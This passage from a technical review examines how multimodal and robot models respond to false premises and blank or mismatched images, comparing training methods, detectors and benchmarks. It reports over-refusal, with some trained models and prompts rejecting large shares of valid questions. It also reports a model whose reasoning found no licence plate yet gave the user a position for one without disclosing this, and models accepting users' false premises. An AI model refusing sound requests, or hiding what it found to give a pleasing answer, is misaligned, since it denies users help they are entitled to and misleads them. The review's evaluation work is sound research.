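| None | 0.447 | 0.724 | 0.372 | 0.246 | 0.016 | 0.490 |
| Valid pairs only | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.956 | 0.000 | 0.562 |
| Valid and black | 0.611 | 0.000 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.000 | 0.590 |
| Valid and same-domain wrong | 0.309 | 0.624 | 0.254 | 0.050 | 0.108 | 0.538 |
| Valid and other-domain wrong | 0.411 | 0.678 | 0.478 | 0.078 | 0.028 | 0.582 |
| Valid and both kinds of wrong | 0.128 | 0.218 | 0.150 | 0.016 | 0.264 | 0.472 |
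| All four kinds of image | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.170 | 0.014 | 0.222 | 0.518 |
| Generic refusals | 0.773 | 0.912 | 0.720 | 0.688 | 0.004 | 0.568 |
| LRV-Instruction data | 0.739 | 0.822 | 0.732 | 0.664 | 0.014 | 0.540 |
| Valid, black and random wrong | 0.058 | 0.000 | 0.162 | 0.012 | 0.240 | 0.484 |
| All four, with one shared refusal | 0.055 | 0.000 | 0.148 | 0.018 | 0.244 | 0.509 |

Training on valid pairs alone made the model answer nearly every bad input, which fits the argument that the ordinary loss does not constrain the model's response to such inputs. Part of the rise may be due to answer length, since the target answers were typically only a word or two long and left no room to mention that the picture shows something else. Instructing the untrained model to answer directly raised the answer rate almost as much.

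Training on one kind of bad image mostly helped the model with that kind. Adding black images to the training data eliminated mirages on black images but left the mirage rate above 0.9 on wrong ones. However, training on wrong images from the same domain also helped the model reject images from other domains, which are easier to recognise. Training on other-domain images did not help with same-domain ones.

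For the generic refusals, the team kept the right image and paired it with questions that no picture could answer, such as who took the photograph. This taught the model to refuse certain questions regardless of the image. On questions about documents, which resembled the unanswerable ones in training, it declined to answer about 60% of the time when the image was bad. In the other seven domains, it declined 5% of the time or less. For half the questions shown with both a right and a wrong image, it gave identical replies to both. Two more seeds gave similar overall results, with mirage rates of up to 0.807.

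Random wrong images reduced mirages as well as the chosen ones did, though accuracy on valid images was about three points lower. A random image was apparently different enough to teach the model to decline, even though negative instructions may benefit from falsehoods close to the truth. Same-domain images may still matter, because about 15% of the random ones (nearly 900 of 6,000 examples) came from the same domain as the question, and training on other-domain images alone had left the same-domain mirage rate at 0.478.

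### Why rejecting a false question does not carry over

The team tuned the model on 12,000 LRV-Instruction examples, half positive and half negative. Its mirage rate rose from 0.447 before tuning to 0.739 after. On black images, where the judge is most reliable, the rate rose less, from 0.724 to 0.822.

This may seem surprising, because a mismatched pair can look like a negative instruction. If a user sends the elephant picture and asks "What is the zebra doing?", the user may have misidentified the animal or attached the wrong photograph. A model that had learned to compare every question with the image should reject the premise in either case.

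But LRV-Instruction can teach something narrower. GPT-4 wrote each negative instruction for a particular picture, so most of its details often fit, and phrases such as "isn't he?" may reveal that something is wrong. The TIDE test uses ordinary questions written about a different image. They contain no such clues, and a model tuned on LRV data has learned to answer questions that look like them.

Many of these questions also don't name a specific thing the model could check for. "What type of drink is this?" contains no false detail like a purple bucket, so to decline it, a model has to notice that the picture contains no drink of any kind.

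The target answers also differ. An LRV answer treats the image as reliable and uses it to correct the question, for example by saying that the bucket is orange. No example trains the model to say that the image is blank or wrong, so the training loss does not reward the model for declining a valid question in such cases.

Training on bad images did not clearly help with false or misleading questions either. On HallusionBench, the yes-or-no test also used for LRV-Instruction, accuracy was 56.2% before TIDE and 56.7% after, a difference well within the margin of error. Under a simpler scoring rule, accuracy fell by 3.6 points. This evidence is only indirect, because not all of HallusionBench's questions have false premises, but it gives no reason to expect one kind of training to replace the other.

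The LRV retest was a single run with one seed, on a newer model than those LRV-Instruction was built for. The human check of the judge did not cover this run. LRV's training examples are largely about everyday photographs, while the test includes many medical scans and documents. Including LRV's negative examples was not enough to prevent mirages, but without a comparison run on the positive examples alone, it is unclear whether they made mirages more or less common. A developer who wants a model to catch both false premises and blank or mismatched images should add such images to the training set. They are easy to make because nobody has to write new questions or detailed corrections.

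### The cost in false rejections

Across its four runs with the full method, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rejected between 3.5% and 25% of valid inputs, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the most false rejections. The trade-off was sharper in the two runs of InternVL3-8B. One had a mirage rate of 13.5% and rejected 6.2% of valid inputs. The other had a mirage rate of 2.9%, the lowest of the 15 runs on the full test, but rejected 44.3% of valid inputs. Its accuracy fell from 52.9% before training to 35.9%.

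Much of the variation between runs is in how readily the model refuses, which a developer can adjust afterwards. Ahmed and colleagues did this by changing the score of the token that begins a refusal. In one Qwen run, this cut the false rejection rate from 0.292 to 0.100 but raised the mirage rate from 0.060 to 0.103.

Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often images are bad. If 1% of 10,000 questions came with a bad image, split evenly among the three kinds, then based on Qwen's averages, training would prevent about 36 mirages and cause about 1,200 extra false rejections. That could still be acceptable for medical scans if a person reviews the rejected cases, but it would not be worthwhile in a general photo app.

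The loss of useful answers is smaller than those rejections suggest. Average accuracy on valid images rose from 0.470 before training to 0.491 after it, so the model would probably have got many of the rejected questions wrong anyway. Part of the training also improved its answers. In the ablation, tuning on valid pairs alone raised accuracy to 0.562, and some of that gain disappeared when the model also learned to decline.

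### Detectors in front of an untrained model

Instead of retraining a model, a developer can place a detector in front of it to block unsuitable images. Miah and colleagues built one from CLIP, the image and text encoder that LLaVA also uses. At each layer, their detector compares the question with small patches of the image and averages the ten best matches. The idea is that these matches should grow stronger through the layers if the image contains what the question is about. The detector combines four measurements into one score:

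score = 0.50 · final + 0.25 · late + 0.15 · gain + 0.10 · slope

Here "final" is the overall similarity between image and question, "late" is the average patch match in the later layers, "gain" is its increase over the earlier layers, and "slope" is the trend across all layers. The model answers only if the score is high enough.

This detector let through 10% of bad images and correctly sorted 83.5% of all inputs into related, unrelated and blank. A version that also used the model's own label for the image let through between 8% and 10% and was slightly more accurate. On one set of chest X-rays, though, the score was no better than chance at distinguishing the right image from another X-ray.

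Ahmed and colleagues compared training against several detectors and prompts on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One detector used the similarity score from SigLIP, an encoder similar to CLIP, and another read the model's internal states. The last column gives the share of valid questions answered correctly, where available.

| Method | Mirage rate | False rejection | Correct on valid images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.447 | 0.016 | 0.552 |
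| SigLIP detector | 0.060 | 0.258 | 0.384 |
| Internal-state detector | 0.054 | 0.382 | 0.402 |
| TIDE, both stages | 0.060 | 0.292 | 0.454 |
| Prompt to decline if unsupported | 0.070 | 0.380 | — |
| Prompt to check support first | 0.008 | 0.714 | — |

The best detectors stopped about as many mirages as TIDE training did, but the TIDE-trained model gave more correct answers. A detector can only block answers, while TIDE also trains the model on valid questions, so a fairer comparison would put the detector in front of a model tuned on the same valid examples. The prompts made the model decline far too often.

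Testing on Qwen2.5-VL-7B also favours the detectors. Any bad image that a detector misses goes to the untrained model, which may answer it, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest mirage rate of the ten models before training. When the team set the SigLIP detector to the same false rejection rate as TIDE across 13 runs, TIDE had a clearly lower mirage rate in nine runs and the detector did in one.

Detectors still have practical advantages. Developers can add a detector that uses a separate encoder to a commercial model whose weights are unavailable, and Miah and colleagues measured only about 0.17 seconds of extra processing before a reply that took 2.7 seconds. Black images need even less processing, since a simple pixel check caught nearly all of them.

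## False premises in segmentation, pointing and robot control

A model that answers in text can always reply that there is no zebra, even if its training did little to encourage this. Other models produce different kinds of output. A segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to whatever the user describes, a pointing model gives coordinates, and a robot model gives movements. If a user asks a segmentation model to mark the zebra in the elephant picture, it can reject the premise only by marking nothing. If every training example contains something to mark, the model is never trained to mark nothing and will probably mark an elephant. Other software may then act on the mask without anyone looking at it.

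Some models cannot return an empty answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *CLEVR-Ref+*, tested two that must choose one box from a list of candidates. Their own model, IEP-Ref, decides separately for each pixel, so it can mark nothing. It was trained on computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes, with no false premises. Even so, it marked no pixels for more than a quarter of 10,000 descriptions that matched nothing in the scene, though it marked something for most of them. IEP-Ref breaks a description into steps, such as finding the spheres and then keeping the red ones, so if there are no spheres, the later steps have nothing to select from.

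For the same reason, pointing models need examples with nothing to point at. PixMo-Points, the pointing data for Molmo, an open model that can answer by pointing, includes requests for things that aren't in the image.

### How SESAME's builders made false descriptions

LISA, a 2023 segmentation model built on LLaVA, writes a short reply containing a special marker, which a second network turns into a mask. In *See, Say, and Segment*, Wu, Biamby and colleagues (2023) tested LISA on descriptions of absent objects, and it produced a mask for every one. LLaVA could report that an object was missing, so the segmentation training seems to have removed that ability.

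The team built SESAME to restore it. SESAME has to detect whether the described object is in the image ("see"), tell the user if it isn't and suggest a correction where possible ("say"), and mark the object if it is ("segment").

The training data came from three existing datasets, RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, in which each phrase describes a particular object in a COCO photograph. GPT-3.5, prompted to act as a "prank expert", received the phrases for a photograph and changed one word in each. "A cat on the chair" could become "a dog on the chair" or "a cat under the chair". This produced about 361,000 false descriptions to go with 379,000 true ones. The original phrase served as the correction for each false description.

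GPT-3.5 had no access to the photographs, and the only cleaning the paper describes was making sure that software could read the output. Some of the "false" descriptions may therefore be true. One of the prompt's examples changes "man in red shirt" to "man in orange shirt", which could describe another man in the same picture.

### One model or two

The team tried two ways of combining the three abilities. The first was a pipeline of two existing models. LLaVA-1.5 checked whether the described object was in the image and suggested an alternative if it wasn't, and LISA produced a mask only if LLaVA-1.5 had confirmed the object. The second was SESAME, a single model trained for all three tasks.

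The table shows results on the RefCOCOg version of the data. The last three columns give segmentation scores out of 100 for tests with different shares of false descriptions.

| Model | False descriptions rejected | True descriptions accepted | None false | Half false | Three quarters false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | 0% | 100% | 68.0 | 39.6 | 34.2 |
| Pipeline | 58.8% | 94.6% | 65.8 | 50.0 | 45.8 |
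| SESAME | 67.9% | 96.6% | 66.0 | 53.8 | 49.8 |

With Pᵢ for the pixels a model marks in example i and Gᵢ for the correct ones, the segmentation score is

cIoU = 100 × Σᵢ |Pᵢ ∩ Gᵢ| / Σᵢ |Pᵢ ∪ Gᵢ|

When the described object is absent, Gᵢ is empty, so any pixels the model marks increase the denominator but not the numerator. An empty mask changes neither. This is why LISA's score falls so far as false descriptions become more common.

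SESAME was better than the pipeline at telling true descriptions from false ones. The acceptance and rejection rates imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.3 for SESAME and 1.8 for the pipeline. Both were equally biased towards acceptance (c ≈ −0.7), so SESAME's advantage did not come just from rejecting more descriptions. But SESAME was trained on the same kind of false descriptions as the test contained, and the pipeline's models were not. A pipeline whose first model was also trained on them might have done as well.

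The same problem affects a second test, which uses indirect descriptions such as "something that produces pollen". A version of SESAME trained on similar material rejected 86.5% of the false descriptions, but also 10% of the true ones. The pipeline rejected 7% and 0.5%, respectively. These comparisons are better evidence for training on negatives than for using one model instead of two.

GPT-4 scored each correction from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched a real description of the intended object. On the RefCOCOg data, SESAME averaged 0.67 and the pipeline 0.55. This average similarity does not measure how many users would find the corrections helpful, although the paper's abstract presents the result as feedback "judged helpful up to 67% of the time".

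### When a correction is only a word swap

SESAME's main training data had nine true descriptions for each false one. The team then added ordinary questions about images and a smaller set of descriptions that named randomly chosen objects absent from the image. The target answers for this smaller set rejected the description without suggesting an alternative. Overall, roughly 7% to 17% of the training examples had a false premise, far below the even split that worked best for LRV-Instruction.

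When the team left out the random descriptions and trained the model to correct every false description, it learned to edit the user's words. When asked for the left bookshelf in a picture with no bookshelf, it replied that the left one was missing but that there was a right one. GPT-3.5 had often made descriptions false by swapping "left" and "right", so swapping them back was often the correct answer, and a model could learn to do this without looking at the image. This doesn't work for a randomly chosen absent object, because no small edit makes the description true. When the training data included random descriptions, the model replied that there was no bookshelf.

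Wu, Biamby and colleagues report that corrections also scored lower without the random descriptions, but they give no figures. Their final model still made similar mistakes. When it could not find the place where piano players should sit, it offered the place where "car players should sit".

### A separate score for presence

SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, marks every object in an image that matches a short noun phrase. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, argue that finding an object and deciding whether it is there at all call for different information. To find it, a model has to concentrate on one small area, but the rest of the scene can help it decide whether the object is present. They therefore split the score of each candidate region into two parts:

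p(region matches phrase) = p(region matches phrase | phrase fits something in the image) × p(phrase fits something in the image)

The second factor, the presence score, is the same for every region. Suppose SAM 3 receives the elephant picture and the word "zebra". The baby elephant might score 0.7 on the first factor, because that factor assumes the picture contains a zebra and the baby elephant is the best match. If the presence score is 0.1, the product is 0.07. SAM 3 keeps only regions that score at least 0.5, so it marks nothing.

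The team trained the presence score on images with and without the named thing, but trained the region scores only on images that contain it. When they also trained the region scores to be low for absent things, as is usual for similar detectors, the overall result was slightly worse.

Splitting the score helped only a little. The main score is the product of how well SAM 3 judged presence, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 is chance, and how well it located things that were present, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding the presence score improved judgements of presence from 0.77 to 0.82 but lowered location from 65.4 to 63.4, so the main score rose by only 1.5 points, to 52.2. In another comparison, training the product of the split score's two parts directly gave 54.9, against 54.0 for training each part separately.

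The team got a larger improvement by replacing SAM 3's presence score with one from a version of the language model Llama 3.2 that it had trained to check annotations. This model received the image and phrase with nothing marked, and judged whether anything was missing. The main score rose from 54.0 to 61.2, compared with 72.8 for people. Checking the premise with a separate model can therefore help, as in the question-answering system that Ishraq and colleagues built, though it means running a second model.

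The weakness of this design is that a presence score below 0.5 blocks every region, however well it matches. Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, found that this often happens with less ordinary phrases. SAM 3 accepted the phrase "camouflaged object" for only 2% of a set of photographs that all contain a camouflaged animal. When they set the presence score to 1 and changed nothing else, the overlap between SAM 3's masks and the correct ones rose from 0.010 to 0.469, which shows that the model had often located the animal in photographs where it rejected the phrase.

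Wording alone could make SAM 3 reject an object that was in the image. On one set of photographs of transparent objects, it accepted "glass" 93% of the time but "see-through object" only 1%, although another part of the network located the objects almost equally well with either phrase. This is a visual version of a familiar problem with negative instructions, where a model rejects a question because of how it is phrased.

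Removing the presence score does not solve the problem. The table shows how often several systems marked something when the phrase was true of the image, and how often they marked nothing when it was false.

| System | Marked something when it should | Marked nothing when it should |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 35.9% | 99.6% |
| SAM 3, presence score set to 1 | 90.5% | 22.4% |
| LISA | 100.0% | 8.1% |
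| SAM 3, fine-tuned with LoRA | 98.2% | 89.2% |
| UNVEIL | 98.8% | 84.7% |

SAM 3's 35.9% is an average over unusual targets such as shadows, mirrors and edges. SAM 3 typically accepted the names of ordinary objects in about 99% of images that contained them. UNVEIL, the researchers' own system, adapts copies of parts of SAM 3. Its presence score is trained on images checked to confirm that the named thing is absent, and this training cannot alter the features that produce the mask. UNVEIL produced much better masks than the fine-tuned SAM 3 but was no better at judging presence. A separate presence score seems useful mainly when its training covers the kinds of phrase that users will enter.

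It can also fail in the opposite direction. Wu, Liu and Zhen cite CAFE, a test with edited photographs in which SAM 3 and other models often produced accurate masks for misleading phrases.

### How many negatives, and how hard

SAM 3's training used far more negatives than SESAME's. In its main set of high-quality annotations, 88.5% of the image-phrase pairs are negative. These pairs are quick to make because nobody has to draw a mask. In one test, each took 30 seconds of human time when people did all the checking and 6 seconds when AI models did most of it. The large share of negatives may also do less harm than in a model that answers in text, because negatives train SAM 3's presence score but not its region scores.

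Many of these negatives are hard, meaning that the phrase names something absent from the image for which an earlier version of SAM 3 still produced a mask. Carion and colleagues varied the number of negatives per image, using smaller models and shorter training.

| Hard negatives per image | Judging presence | Locating things | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 62.4 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 62.9 | 39.4 |
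| 15 | 0.67 | 62.4 | 41.8 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 62.8 | 43.0 |

The first five negatives produced about three quarters of the gain, and almost all of the gain came from better judgements of presence. These models had skipped the final stage of training for the presence score, so the negatives helped even without that stage.

The experiment shows that training on more hard negatives helps, but it doesn't show that the negatives need to be hard, because the team did not compare them with the same number of easy ones. The test also contains hard negatives, which favours models trained on them.

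The difficulty of negative examples may matter more for a model like SAM 3 than for one that answers in text, because SAM 3 scores how well each region matches the phrase. Nothing in the elephant picture looks like a pizza, so SAM 3 would probably reject "pizza" without further training and would learn little from the example. Models that follow the wording of a request can accept even obvious falsehoods, as LLaVA did on POPE's random objects, so they can still learn from easy negatives. LISA, which answers through a language model, does the same, producing a mask even for a bicycle in a picture with nothing like one.

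The other evidence favours mixing random falsehoods with near misses. SESAME needed both random absent objects and near misses, and TIDE's random wrong images reduced mirages as much as its deliberately chosen ones. A developer could start with both kinds and then add more of the falsehoods the model still accepts, which is close to what Meta did.

### Robots and impossible instructions

A vision-language-action model controls a robot based on a camera image and an instruction. Its training data are usually recordings of successful tasks, in which the instruction fits the scene and the robot always acts.

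Such training can also teach a model to ignore the instruction, in which case it cannot detect a false one. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without any instructions had a 44.6% success rate across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. The test scenes closely resembled the training scenes, so the model could usually infer the task from its view of the table. The earlier argument about mutual information applies here with the roles reversed. If each scene always goes with the same task, the instruction adds no information about the action, and training does not push the model to use it.

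In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reject instructions with false premises. Their system, IVA (Instruct-Verify-and-Act), can reply in words as well as move. The training data came from nine simulated tasks, with 800 recordings of each. The team inserted false instructions at 10% of the steps. About 65% of the recordings contained plausible ones, such as "open the middle block" in a scene with drawers, and another 20% contained absurd ones, such as "open the top elephant". The rest had only true instructions.

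In 225 test runs, IVA detected 100% of the plausible false instructions and 97.78% of the absurd ones. It completed 42.67% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 38.67% for the baseline model, LLaRVA. Each completion rate has a margin of error of more than eight points, so the difference is not evidence that the training helped with ordinary tasks, but there is no sign of a large loss either. The test used the same nine tasks and the same two kinds of false instruction as the training, so the detection rates do not show how IVA would perform in unfamiliar settings.

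*RationalVLA* (2025) covers more kinds of bad instruction. Its more than 14,000 examples include instructions that are unsafe, physically impossible or irrelevant to the scene. *VLN-NF* (2026) deals with robots that have to find something in a building. To create false instructions, a language model replaces the target with a plausible alternative, and a vision-language model checks that the alternative is absent. A robot cannot tell from a single view whether there is a piano somewhere in a house, so it has to search before it rejects the instruction. Simply adding "not found" to the actions it can choose may make it give up too early.

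Robot models without such training usually try to carry out the task anyway. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight models in simulation with instructions that were contradictory, named absent objects, stated false spatial relations or asked for physically impossible actions, and compared each run with one in which the same model received the original, valid instruction. π0.5 completed the original task 94.5% of the time with a valid instruction and 77.2% with an invalid one. For OpenVLA, the figures were 78.7% and 22.5%.

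A robot can fail by trying the task and dropping the object, so OpenVLA's low second figure does not necessarily show refusal. To tell the two apart, Hou and colleagues looked at cases where a model succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with the invalid one. In the failed runs, the robot's hand still moved, on average, 59% to 74% as far towards the original object as it had in the successful runs. Some of this movement may be reasonable, for example if the object is there and only its destination is missing. But a test that counts every failure as a refusal would make these models look much safer than they are.

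The team also prompted the models to check the premises and stop if they found a conflict, but this did not reliably make them stop. For π0-FAST, the prompt lowered completion of the original task by 20.8 points on invalid instructions but by 38.8 points on valid ones.

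## Testing whether the training worked

After training a model on negative instructions, a developer needs to know how often the model rejects false premises and how often it wrongly rejects true ones. Many published scores give only one of these rates or merge both into a single number.

### What the common measures hide

| Measure | What it gives | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on yes-or-no questions | The share of answers that are right | Which way the model errs, and whether it would correct a premise nobody asked about |
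| F1 | Precision and recall for one of the two answers, combined | How well the model does on the other answer |
| Share of "yes" answers | The model's leaning towards "yes" | Whether the answers are right, since a coin toss also gives 50% |
| Premise rejection rate | The share of false premises the model rejects | Needless rejections, and corrections that are themselves wrong |
| False rejection rate | The share of sound questions the model rejects | False premises the model accepts |
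| Model judge's grade | An assessment of free-text replies | The judge's mistakes and the effect of its instructions |

High accuracy on existence questions is weak evidence that a model will reject false premises. Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B both score about 89% on POPE's existence questions, but Wang and colleagues found that each rejected only 58% of the false premises about look-alikes in PVFH-Bench.

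F1 scores from different tests may not be comparable, because researchers calculate them for different answers. On POPE, F1 measures how well a model finds the "yes" cases, so a model that accepts everything scores 0.67. On CP-Bench, the test for Antidote, F1 measures how well a model finds the false premises, so a model that accepts everything scores 0 and one that rejects everything scores 0.67.

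A judge's grades depend on how its instructions define a good reply. Suppose an image shows a newspaper but no magazine, and the user asks whether the magazine is on the left or the right. A model might reply that there is no magazine but the newspaper is on the left. Seed-2.0-Lite often replied this way in PVFH-Bench. Qwen3.5-Flash, the main judge, scored it 68.6% on look-alike premises, while GPT-5.4-mini, using the same criteria, scored it 54.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to these mixed replies, which GPT-5.4-mini graded more strictly.

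*MMOOC* (2026) differs even more from PVFH-Bench. Some of its yes-or-no questions contain a false or unsupported premise, but the main question can still be answered from the image, and the correct answer is "yes" or "no". In PVFH-Bench, a bare "yes" or "no" to a presupposing question counts as wrong. The ranking of a model trained to correct every premise and one trained to answer the main question could therefore reverse between the two tests.

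The judges in PVFH-Bench and FPCO-Dialog, a test with repeated false premises, also don't see the image. Ma and colleagues gave FPCO-Dialog's judges the correct version of each question and asked only whether the reply corrected the known error. If a user calls a train a bus and the model replies that it is a tram, the judges would probably count that as a correction. Judges may still make mistakes when they see the image. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), whose title is its main finding, benchmarked 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna.

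Model judges still seem fairly dependable when they only have to decide whether a reply rejects a known falsehood. In PVFH-Bench, a human grader agreed with the judge, Qwen3.5-Flash, on 95.5% of 200 replies. In FPCO-Dialog, two of the researchers labelled 360 replies. Their agreement with each other was 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement with the two judges ranged from 0.83 to 0.86.

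### Why both rates have to appear together

Suppose users send 1,000 questions and 5% of them have a false premise. Before training, a model rejects 60% of the false premises and wrongly rejects 2% of the true ones. After training, it rejects 95% of the false premises and 10% of the true ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False premises accepted, out of 50 | 20 | 2.5 |
| True premises rejected, out of 950 | 19 | 95 |
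| Total errors | 39 | 97.5 |
| Share of the model's rejections that are right | 61% | 33% |

Training prevents 17.5 errors and causes 76 new ones. After it, two out of three rejections contradict a user who was right.

A test with equal numbers of true and false premises would make the training look successful, because accuracy would rise from 79% to 92.5% and F1 for finding false premises from 0.74 to 0.93. On the users' own questions, the same F1 would fall from 0.61 to 0.49.

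Let s be the share of questions with a false premise. Training prevents 0.35 errors for each false premise and causes 0.08 for each true one, so it breaks even when

0.35 · s = 0.08 · (1 − s)

s = 0.08 / 0.43 ≈ 18.6%

If accepting a false premise and rejecting a true one are equally harmful, this training reduces harm only when more than 18.6% of questions have a false premise. If 5% of questions do, it reduces harm only when accepting a false premise is more than 76 / 17.5 ≈ 4.3 times as harmful as rejecting a true one.

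The model has nevertheless become better at telling true premises from false ones, with d′ rising from about 2.3 to 2.9, but it also rejects premises much more readily. If the developer could adjust it to reject only 2% of true premises again, it should still catch about 81% of the false ones, leaving about 29 errors per 1,000 questions, compared with 39 before training. This estimate relies on the normal curves behind d′. Ahmed and colleagues showed with blank and wrong images that such an adjustment is practical.

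When false premises are rare, the false rejection rate also needs a more precise measurement than the premise rejection rate. In this example, one extra percentage point of false rejection adds 9.5 errors, while one extra point of premise rejection removes only 0.5. A hundred sound questions are too few, because a model that rejects none of them could still reject about 3% of sound questions overall. With 1,000 sound questions, the margin of error on a rate of 2% is a little under one point.

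### PVFH-Bench and its missing control

*How Easy is It to Fool Your Multimodal LLMs?* introduced MAD-Bench, an early test of false premises, in 2024. Li and colleagues, who built the Judge Before Answer dataset, criticised it for having fewer than 1,000 examples. PVFH-Bench, from October 2026, is hardly larger, with 258 images and 1,032 questions. Its advantage is that it asks four related questions about each image, which help show where a model starts to go wrong. The direct questions, for example, let developers see that models often accepted a look-alike even when they could recognise that it was absent.

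The labels appear to be accurate. The human check confirmed 113 of 114 "absent" labels and 41 of 43 "present" labels. But each model answered only 258 questions of each kind, which gives a score near 50% a margin of error of about six points, so small differences between models on the look-alike questions may be due to chance.

Qwen3.5-Plus, which scored highest without reasoning, had also chosen the pairs of objects. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini regrade the replies to check for bias, and Qwen3.5-Plus stayed first. This tests for bias in the grading, but not for any advantage Qwen3.5-Plus had on pairs it had chosen itself. Repeating the evaluation with pairs chosen by another model would test for that.

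The benchmark also lacks a presupposing question about an object that is present, such as "Is the newspaper mainly in the upper half or the lower half?", so it cannot show whether a model has learned to reject all questions about location. A program that always answered that the object was not there would get only the questions about real objects wrong and would score 75% overall, slightly above the 72.9% average of the real models. A developer who uses PVFH-Bench to test a model trained on negative instructions should add the missing question.

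### When step-by-step reasoning makes things worse

Wang and colleagues ran five of the models both with and without reasoning before the answer. The table gives the averages.

| What the question was about | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the real object is present | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Whether the absent look-alike is present | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| Where an ordinary absent object is | 84.7% | 74.4% |
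| Where the absent look-alike is | 60.9% | 40.2% |

Reasoning slightly improved answers about whether the look-alike was there, but it lowered the rejection rate for look-alike premises by 21 points. The rate fell for all five models, most for Qwen3.5-Plus (from 74.8% to 36.8%) and least for Qwen3-VL-32B (from 58.1% to 44.2%).

In more than two thirds of the reasoning models' errors on look-alike premises, the same model had correctly said, when asked directly, that the look-alike object was not in the image. Another model classified the reasons for these failures. Most often, the failing model's reasoning treated the real object as evidence for the absent one. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus described a folded paper as "a newspaper or a large magazine", then called it the magazine and gave its position.

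In another case, the question was whether a licence plate was to the left or right of a street sign. Qwen3.5-Plus concluded in its reasoning that there was no licence plate, then wrote "But I have to answer the question." It considered which other sign the user might mean and answered that the licence plate was on the right, without telling the user that it had found no plate.

Wang and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of the two Seed models from minimal to high, and neither model improved consistently as it increased. False premises also tended to produce longer reasoning.

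Differences in training may explain part of the measured drop for the two Qwen3-VL models, because the comparison is between separately trained "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions. This problem does not affect Qwen3.5-Plus and the Seed models, which fell by 16 to 38 points. The second judge graded only the runs without reasoning, so it provides no check on the lower scores.

These results seem to conflict with JBA-GRPO, in which Li and colleagues improved a model's ability to judge premises by training it to reason before answering. The most likely explanation is that the models had learned to use reasoning for different purposes. Li and colleagues trained theirs on examples that analysed the premise, then rewarded it for judging the premise correctly. General training in reasoning may instead reward a model for finding an answer, which would encourage it to look for something that could pass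 as a magazine. The licence plate case fits this explanation.

The tests also differ. PVFH-Bench uses look-alikes, and most of its questions offer two answers that both accept the false premise. The Judge Before Answer test includes premises that a model can reject from general knowledge, and it resembles the data Li and colleagues trained on. Running the JBA-GRPO model on PVFH-Bench with and without its reasoning would show how much the reasoning contributes and whether the training carries over to harder questions.

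### FPCO-Dialog and repeated false premises

In a real conversation, a user may repeat the same mistake several times. Ma and colleagues built FPCO-Dialog, published in September 2026, to test this. It has 1,080 photographs, with ten questions about each. The first three questions describe something in the photograph correctly, and the other seven repeat one error, such as calling a train a bus. The model receives the whole conversation with each question, including its own earlier replies.

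The researchers tested 20 models. For nine of them, the table gives the share of false descriptions each model corrected and how often it wrongly corrected true descriptions in the first three turns.

| Model | Turn 4, the first with the error | Turn 10 | All seven turns | True descriptions wrongly corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Max | 70.3% | 69.2% | 68.8% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.5% | 65.9% | 65.4% | 1.8% |
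| Qwen3.6-Plus | 69.0% | 62.1% | 63.3% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3% | 58.9% | 58.8% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.5% | 58.0% | 58.7% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 47.5% | 48.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.8% | 26.7% | 29.4% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 29.9% | 14.0% | 16.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 7.3% | 8.3% | 7.9% | 0.0% |

Some newer models corrected fewer false descriptions than older ones. GPT-4.1 corrected twice as many as GPT-5.4, and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also the two judges, but when each was scored only by the other, its result changed by less than one point.

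Some of the low rates may reflect a tendency to give short answers. When asked which way a "sedan" was facing, GPT-5.4 replied "Toward the left", although the vehicle was a pickup truck. Qwen3.6-Plus gave the same direction but pointed out the error first. The same tendency could have lowered the score of GPT-5, which also did poorly on KoNA's compound requests with false premises. The limit on output length, which Ma and colleagues set at 512 tokens or more for the GPT-5 family, may also have contributed. If hidden reasoning counted towards that limit, some replies may have ended early.

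Half of the 20 models corrected the error at least five percentage points less often in the last turn than in the first turn that contained it. Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell furthest, by 16 points. Some of this decline may be reasonable, since a person who has already said that the vehicle is a train might not say so six more times. But a model that accepted the error in turn 4 has its own mistaken reply in the conversation, which could make it more likely to accept the error again. The published averages do not separate these cases. To separate them, a developer would have to follow individual conversations and count how many contained no correction.

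The type of error mattered more than the turn. On average, models corrected 56% of wrong identities, 41% of wrong attributes and 15% of wrong locations. They corrected half the wrong attributes when the picture had a single clear subject, but only 34% when several subjects overlapped. There was no such decline for wrong identities. A single overall score could rise because a model got better at correcting wrong identities, such as a train called a bus, while still missing most wrong locations.

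The low rate of false corrections is encouraging, but all the true descriptions came before the first error. The test therefore does not show whether a model becomes more likely to reject true descriptions after it has corrected a user several times. Adding a few true descriptions at the end would measure this.

A shorter test would be enough for some purposes. In turn 4, wrong identities were already corrected most often and wrong locations least often, and the order stayed the same when Ma and colleagues repeatedly sampled just 360 images. The later turns are still needed to measure how corrections change during a conversation.

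### The frontier models of late 2026

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both released in September 2026, appear to have no published results on false premises about images. PVFH-Bench and FPCO-Dialog include neither model, and the relevant parts of the developers' reports cover other tests.

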